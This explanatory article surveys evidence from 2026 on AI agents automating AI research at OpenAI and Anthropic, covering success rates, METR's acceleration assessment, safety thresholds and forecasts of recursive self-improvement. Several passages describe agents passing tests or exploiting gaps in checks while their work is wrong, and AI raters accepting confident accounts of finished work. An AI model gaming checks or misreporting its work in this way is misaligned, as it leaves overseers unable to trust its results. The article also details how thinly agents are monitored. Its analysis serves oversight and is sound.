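The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working without human help succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them. A monitoring agent mostly reads logs and looks for crashes or odd results. To launch a run, an agent probably has to get many settings right across a lot of internal software, and one wrong setting can ruin the run.

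Agents are also good at fixing broken experiments. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, researchers didn't start asking people in another channel instead.

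Interpreting results is harder to delegate to agents. TechRadar reports that agents complete 58% of analytical tasks without help. But work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher who can't tell which analyses are wrong has to check them all, so the success rates are less reassuring than they appear.

Specialists quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the November report, said that *GPT-6 Astra* and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra rest mostly on human ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped to carry them out. Those in pretraining had worked out some solutions with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which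 ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

These are recollections, and people easily forget who in a conversation first had an idea. But they fit OpenAI's usage data, in which high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what agents write. People also decide when work has to stop. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted research on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. Researchers moved other models onto most of the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop.

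### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a coding model stops too early when its code fails tests, because most of its training problems needed only one attempt. She wants to add problems that take several rounds of fixes. The table shows the stages of this hypothetical experiment at a laboratory like OpenAI's. The last column gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed without help at each kind of work, as reported in TechRadar, the Russian account and OpenAI's own summary.

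| Step | What the agent does | What the researcher does | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Searches past experiments and suggests variants | Decides that the question is worth the chips | No estimate |
| Training problems | Writes broken programs and tests for them | Checks a sample for problems with cheap tricks | 29% |
| Code | Adds the problems to the training software | Reviews the changes | 43% |
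| Launch | Starts two small runs, with and without the new problems | Approves the settings and the cost | 35% |
| Monitoring | Watches the logs and reports crashes | Decides what to do about anything strange | 79% |
| Analysis | Compares the two models and draws the graphs | Judges whether the difference is real and useful | 58% |
| Write-up | Drafts a summary for colleagues | Argues for or against using the problems in the next big model | 69% |

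If these rates applied to a single experiment and the steps were independent, an agent would complete all six rated steps without help about 1.4% of the time. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the rates are averages over easy and difficult tasks, and an agent that does well on one step of an experiment may be more likely to do well on the next. But the calculation explains how agents can do most of the labour in a laboratory where almost no experiment runs from start to finish without a person.

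It also explains why a little help is so valuable. If the researcher corrects a wrong setting at launch, the agent can then do hours of monitoring and analysis that would otherwise have been wasted. She can then spend more of her own time on the work in the third column.

### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has passed review and joined the company's shared software, so the figure excludes discarded drafts. Every merged line counts equally, whether it belongs to a routine test or a new training method. Google reports a similar figure, 75% of new code, but this apparently covers software for all its products, so it is weaker evidence about AI research.

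Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that engineers now each produce about eight times as much code as before. The two figures are somewhat hard to reconcile. If Claude writes exactly 80% of the code, each engineer still writes 1.6 times as much by hand as before they had Claude. They would be writing less by hand than before only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. Claude's real share may be well above 80%, or the two figures may cover different code.

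Anthropic now produces so much new code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company regards this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL1 and AL2 cover more limited help.

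If a program feeds data to the chips too slowly, an engineer at AL3 might work out the cause, divide the repair into parts and have Claude write each one. At AL4, she would describe the symptom, and Claude would find the cause, then write and test the repair while she supervised. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem itself and put the repair into use with nobody involved, which matches the definition in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

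In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of it (AL3). None of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. A separate rater can catch some mistakes, but two versions of Claude may make the same ones, such as accepting a confident account of finished work without checking it. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure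 more than it would distort the rise since February.

The size of the rise is also hard to interpret because a small increase in AI's share of the labour can greatly increase the share of tasks it leads. Suppose a laboratory has ten equal tasks and AI "leads" a task once it does more than half of it. In February, AI does 45% of every task, so it leads none. By August, it does 55% of three tasks and still 45% of the other seven. It now leads 30% of the tasks, but its share of the labour has risen only from 45% to 48%. The increase in AI's share of the labour at Anthropic was probably much larger than in this example, given how much code Claude writes, but the share of tasks AI leads doesn't measure that increase.

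The word "supervises" also covers very different amounts of attention. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to a person. Engineers may look closely at their own agents' results, but people see very little of the work that leads to them.

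This worries AISI, whose leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, if models produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that those systems miss could affect later models. The danger can begin before AI development is fully automated, as soon as reviewers fall behind, and Anthropic says review is already its bottleneck.

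### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the research question and can help along the way. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would do more but still work under human supervision.

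In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. According to Inc. Russia, the average researcher was directing nearly six agent-workdays a day by the time of AISI's letter, up from about half of one at the start of the year.

A ratio of 3.1 counts agents' working time, so it doesn't mean that they did three-quarters of the research. Five agents that each spend eight hours on a different version of a repair count as five agent-workdays, even if four versions fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figures also count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers.

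The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the company's list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. Inc. Russia reports that September's total was about twice what OpenAI paid its researchers, excluding shares. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower, and people use more of anything their employer provides freely. Still, OpenAI could have used the chips for experiments or paying customers, so it evidently thinks the agents are worth a good deal.

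Success rates are more direct evidence about the claim. OpenAI has a model classify past sessions by whether the agent completed the task, how long a person would have needed, and whether someone intervened. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. This is compatible with an intern who works "under human direction", but these tasks take about a day or less, so they are weaker evidence about tasks of a few days, where more can go wrong.

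Using the same data, Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they reached 80% on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, whereas METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. He also finds that agents did no better in July than their average for January to July. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, and that agents are far from sustaining the weeks or months of work that fully autonomous self-improvement would need.

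He acknowledges that the two situations aren't directly comparable. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and an automatic score, whereas a researcher may type one vague sentence and explain the rest later. If she interrupts an agent that is succeeding because she has changed her mind about a graph, the task no longer counts as unaided, although the agent made no mistake. These differences would make the 15-minute figure too low as a measure of ability. But researchers probably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make it too high.

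The trend has also not stayed flat. In OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole increase. Naam's point about reliability still holds, because an agent that fails more than half the time on tasks of a few hours can't be left alone with a month of work. His point counts against self-improvement in the strict sense, but much less against a loop in which a person helps the agent when it gets stuck.

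### Code, tasks and progress

The companies' percentages are easy to confuse. For example, a team might improve a model's benchmark score by ten points in three months. Agents wrote 8,500 of the 10,000 lines of code it merged, or 85%, and led 50 of its 200 tasks, or 25%. Seven of the ten points came from one change to the training data, which a researcher thought of and an agent implemented in 40 lines.

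AI's share of the progress is harder to state. One could put it at 30% or less because most of the gain came from a human idea, but the team might not have tested that idea without agents. If the researcher had 15 ideas that looked equally good, and the team had time to test only five without agents, it would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the one that worked. Dividing the ten points between the person and the agents doesn't capture that both were necessary. A better question is how much the team would have achieved in the same three months without AI.

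Counting code or tasks can overstate AI's effect. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warns that people use AI for low-value tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. An extra dashboard, for example, adds code and completes a task but may not improve the next model. The counts can also understate AI's effect. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for dividing up grids of numbers that sped up every training run that used it.

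*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. If agents do take over the engineering, researchers should spend more of their hours choosing and judging experiments. These measures might come closer to showing how much better models become because of AI, but they would still only measure the development process.

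OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation a question similar to the "without AI" question. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer implies that 60 people with agents get at least as much done as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. These are opinions from people used to working with the tools, and some of them might underestimate how much they need their colleagues.

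METR found that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing even faster, so AI's own contribution may explain only part of the speedup.

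## How much faster AI progress has become

METR's figure for Anthropic comes from an investigation inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR researchers studied internal data to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from using AI. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

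### The evidence METR had

Anthropic gave the researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures for computing power and staff numbers, and internal survey results. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to extracts from the assessment quoted by the AI blogger Zvi. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but they let it use their models for free, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

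METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers make faster progress.

METR therefore reached two results that are easy to confuse. It calculated a speed-up of 1.9 from benchmark scores. It also used the hidden evidence to reach an overall judgement that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Most of the team, but not all, accepted this judgement. They also said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them.

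Zvi thinks METR has a stronger case, and that the public calculation is only the part it was free to share. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it might not persuade everyone who saw it.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

The calculation uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in October 2023, 110 a year later and 120 in October 2025. The score then rises to 139 by October 2026. These are invented numbers, but they show the method:

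rate before = (120 − 100) / 2 years = 10 points a year

rate after = (139 − 120) / 1 year = 19 points a year

ratio = 19 / 10 = 1.9.

The ratio of 1.9 means that the company made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old pace, not that its newest model is 1.9 times as capable as the old one. METR estimates the old and new rates of progress by fitting trends to many models, and its 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

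That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on how the index treats the difficulty of tasks. If a new model solves ten tasks that its predecessor couldn't, the size of the gain depends on how much harder those tasks are than the rest. Different assumptions about difficulty give ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

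The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like a faster trend. In the invented example, the company could have gained nine points from one unusually good model and otherwise kept to its old pace of ten points a year. The score in October 2026 would still be 139, but a year later it would be 149 after a single jump and 158 if the faster pace had continued. The scores of publicly released models could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with little change otherwise. Anthropic also had three newer models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and their scores made a lasting change look more likely. Their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

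These models had no release date, so METR had to choose another way to date them. One of the most useful dates was the day a model became available to most of its developer's employees. Outsiders who follow only product launches can therefore miss several months of progress, when employees are already using the new model to help develop the next one.

METR says it may also have overestimated the change if Anthropic was improving unusually slowly before October 2025, because a return to a normal pace would then look like acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. So the evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that its pace has fully doubled.

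The AECI also consists mostly of well-specified tasks with easily checked answers. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so scores could rise faster than models' ability to handle open-ended projects. But METR also warns that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary.

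### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. This only partly answers the objection in *Iron Makes Iron* that Anthropic's spending on computing power may explain its progress, because a company can also use computing power for experiments and for running AI agents. The effect of computing power used to run agents is hard to separate from AI's own contribution, since the agents can't work without chips.

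About 80% of the acceleration in October came from AI, by METR's tentative estimate. The calculation below shows what this means if the pace is 1.9 times the old one:

extra pace = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

part due to AI = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

pace without AI = 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18.

On these figures, Anthropic would have sped up by 18% even without AI's help, and AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The 80% figure is a subjective judgement about a single month. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

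Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working fully autonomously. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but they tried far more once AI could write the code.

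If METR is even roughly right, AI can substantially speed up its own development while people still choose the ideas and run the projects. This is strong evidence against the claim that such a speedup requires autonomous AGI. It doesn't show how long the speedup can last before human decisions become the bottleneck. The researchers also described early "signs of life" in autonomous work on model training, so people may not keep these roles for long.

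### Why the staff report much larger gains

In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their average estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. Employee productivity and the pace of model improvement are different measures, so people can work 12 times as fast while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

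In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains in three steps how they could both be right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the hidden evidence.

Models improve through better software and more training computation. Suppose each contributed 0.5 units of progress at the old pace. If total progress doubles to 2 units while computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute 1.5 units, three times as much as before. Cotra puts the software speedup at about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole change.

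Second, software progress needs both people's work and experiments. If the two matter equally, then in a simple model

software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, labour must become four times as productive (2²) to double the speed of software progress, and nine times as productive (3²) to triple it.

Third, the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that it would take about ten times as much, meaning that each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day, including all the thinking and talking. That is worth more than a team of ten, because ten people also have to coordinate.

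The answer depends heavily on the starting figures. The table shows her first two steps applied to three cases, on the assumption that software accounted for half of the old pace and that any other causes also worked through software.

| Total pace compared with before | Share of the change due to AI | Speed-up of software progress from AI | Labour productivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 9 times |
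| 1.9 | 80% | 2.1 | 4.2 times |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.6 | 2.4 times |

METR's central estimates imply a factor of about four before allowing for harder discoveries. If the ratio should include other laboratories' models, a factor of two or three would be enough. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the employees' 12 therefore supports either figure less than it appears to.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees voted by clicking an emoji, which takes little thought. METR also pointed out that one employee's gain is not the same as the whole company's gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

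People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers did some real tasks with AI tools and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. METR then had an agent attempt a small set of the same tasks. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed human review, which suggests that automated tests can make a tool look more useful than it is.

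The trial used the tools of early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how useful AI was in late 2026. They are still a good reason to doubt self-reports. METR's February progress report (2026) describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers. Trials like the earlier one are becoming harder to run well, because they need people who will do some of their work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are the least likely to agree, and leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is.

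Other estimates are lower than 12. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's merged code that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

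Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain for the first version of Mythos in April. Redwood Research replied that a true fourfold speed-up, with staff doing everything four times as fast, was very unlikely. Later events make that scepticism look somewhat less justified, but don't show that it was wrong about April. The true gain in October may have been between about twofold and tenfold.

### Anthropic's threshold and its changing estimates

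The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Progress crosses that threshold if Anthropic observes or expects it to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

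Neither condition requires autonomy, so the threshold can apply while people still direct every project. This fits what happened at Anthropic better than a test for full automation would. METR (2026) had already raised this problem in its review of the company's February risk report, objecting that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

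In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, as Brinsa notes. METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, so "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

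METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for the speed of research. Both conclusions can be true because such a threshold can be crossed before any existing model is especially dangerous.

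Zvi reports later estimates from Anthropic of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. (A system card is the technical and safety document that accompanies a model.) In its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

| Date | Document | Estimate |
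|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August 2026 | The private version | Just under 2, but plausibly more |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's assessment | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| By early November 2026 | S-1 | Threshold may be imminent |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9 on the index, and about 2 overall |

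The table mostly shows outsiders getting closer to an estimate Anthropic already had, not a steady rise from 1.5 to 1.9. "At least 1.5" is a lower limit, and the private estimate was already close to two in August. The 1.9 figure is higher than the 1.7 figure because METR included newer, unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

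Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is plausible, but METR's ratio compares the current pace with the earlier average, while the policy compares it with the best sustained earlier pace. If Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year on average and by 12 in its best sustained period, a pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, so a pace that is still rising could meet the condition before it has doubled.

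### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but thought the exact amount was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and give other laboratories a "roadmap", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

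This is a real difficulty, because a technique that speeds up research would help any competitor who reads about it. The difficulty is smaller for a figure showing how fast the company is progressing. McCandlish said Anthropic would share its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. On 30 November, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced measures to slow Anthropic down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's behaviour. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model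 for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wants a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones.

A wait of 14 days would slow the loop only slightly, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so a new one arrived every month or two. A wait of 60 to 90 days might therefore leave researchers one or two models behind most of the time. That would reduce AI's contribution by the difference between the newest model and the one they were using, which could be large if the gain really doubled within a few months.

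Tech Trenches doubts in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders could tell whether either measure had any effect. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The essay also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its S-1. This suggests that Anthropic did postpone something, because misleading investors in an S-1 is a legal risk.

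### Evidence from beyond Anthropic

The industry as a whole doesn't show the same acceleration. After April 2024, Epoch AI's index of the best available models rose roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. But in September 2026, Epoch put its rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. That figure should have been higher if every leading company had doubled its pace in late 2025 and released its models promptly.

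One explanation for the gap is that the public models are out of date. Zvi quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when the data include the companies' internal models. Another explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and then caught up. For example, if Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year while the leaders gained 15, and it now gains 19, its pace has risen by a factor of 1.9 but is only about 1.3 times the leaders' pace. This is compatible with METR's lower figure of 1.4 when other laboratories are included. Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If hidden models account for the gap, the public index should rise faster once companies release them.

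Revenue is a rough sign of whether AI is becoming more useful outside benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By May 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Combined growth can speed up like this even if no single company's growth does, because faster-growing companies come to make up more of the total. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold.

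Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its current pace as it becomes most of the total.

Research on ordinary software also suggests caution about measuring progress by the amount of code. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Some of the extra code presumably went into work that never reached users, or that few of them wanted. Anthropic's figures also show a smaller gain in results than in code, with eight times as much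 code per engineer but roughly twice the progress. That is still a far larger gain than the 30% rise in software releases. The findings on ordinary software are therefore a good reason to discount the eightfold figure, but less reason to doubt METR's, which already measures results.

### How forecasts have changed

METR's assessment surprised people who follow AI progress closely. Zvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra calls the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

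That extrapolation requires more than the doubling METR found. If the pace doubles once and stays there, each year brings two years' progress at the old pace. If the pace instead doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months and the third three months, so infinitely many would fit into two years. No real process could do this, and a single comparison between two periods can't establish even that faster progress causes further acceleration.

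METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this assessment, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check which possible limits METR considered most serious.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Jack Clark has a longer timeline, with a 60% chance that an AI will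 create its successor without people by the end of 2028.

Forecasts from the automation index depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of work that Claude leads kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, as it did up to August, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it instead kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level by November 2026. Todd's dates lie between these two, but six months of data can't show which path the share will follow. The hardest tasks may also take much longer to automate than the rest.

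Others think the evidence doesn't justify such short forecasts. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who objects that METR's report "is missing too much". It also reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Even among people who worry about extreme risks from AI, the more common view is still that these are a few years away rather than a few months. Cotra partly agrees with the sceptics, and thinks the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

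## What AI systems achieve in research on their own

Anthropic's staff said AI had sped up their research mainly by helping people, which leaves open how much AI could do alone. Usage records are weak evidence on this, because researchers choose what to delegate and step in when they like. Tests that give every system the same task and no human help are more informative. In such tests, agents do extremely well when a program can score each attempt, but much worse when someone has to judge whether a result is valuable.

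### Making existing code faster

In one of its regular tests, Anthropic gives a model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Within about a year, Anthropic's best result rose from roughly three times the original speed to 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

These scores exaggerate the growth in skill, because separate improvements multiply. Six changes that each double the speed make the code 64 times as fast, so a score of 52 equals a little under six doublings, and a score of 3 equals about one and a half. Scores also depend on how slow the code was to begin with. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's training software before AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and that 1% was probably worth more than a much larger speedup on a small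 practice model.

Anthropic also told investors about a real job of this kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. It said Claude Mythos Preview took about three days, with "basically no human intervention", to do the software work needed to run one of the company's models on AMD's MI355X chips. Claude wrote or adapted almost all the kernels that control the chip's calculations. Anthropic said moving to a new chip used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months.

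The two figures aren't directly comparable. The three days covered only prompt processing, in which a model reads its input, and only to "a useful level of performance". The earlier figure comes from Anthropic's experience with other chips, and the company gave both figures while trying to sell shares. But even if engineers could have done this narrower job in a month, Claude would have been about ten times as fast. In August 2025, AMD's researchers had published a kernel-writing agent that got only 19 of 30 test kernels right, Tom's Hardware reports.

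A kernel can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Testers usually run it on a few random inputs of one size and accept it if the output is close to that of a trusted program. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) applied 12 stricter checks to 2,638 machine-written kernels that a public system had already accepted. At least one check failed for 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% had errors that rounding could not explain.

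One fault was keeping a running total in 16-bit numbers where the trusted program used 32 bits. In the standard 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a program that adds up ones never gets past that number. It would pass a test with 500 ones but give the wrong answer for 10,000. Other kernels failed when the size of the input changed, or gave an ordinary number where the right answer was infinite or undefined.

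Shrestha examined the output of one public system, and AI companies may test their own kernels more thoroughly. But the finding is a good reason to ask how a benchmark checks correctness before trusting a large speed-up, especially since an agent that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find a gap in the test.

### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI uses tests like these to decide how dangerous its models' research skills are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each risky capability. A High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could create new ways. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

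Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively through fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent better than human scientists, or by progress that takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and stays that fast for several months.

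The High threshold therefore requires no independence, since the researchers can still direct everything. Anthropic's threshold and the speed condition for Critical don't strictly require it either.

In July 2026, OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold. Its flagship at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nevertheless post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after a "fairly underspecified prompt". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol found suitable training settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Launching a run is hard for agents but takes much less originality than working out a better way to train.

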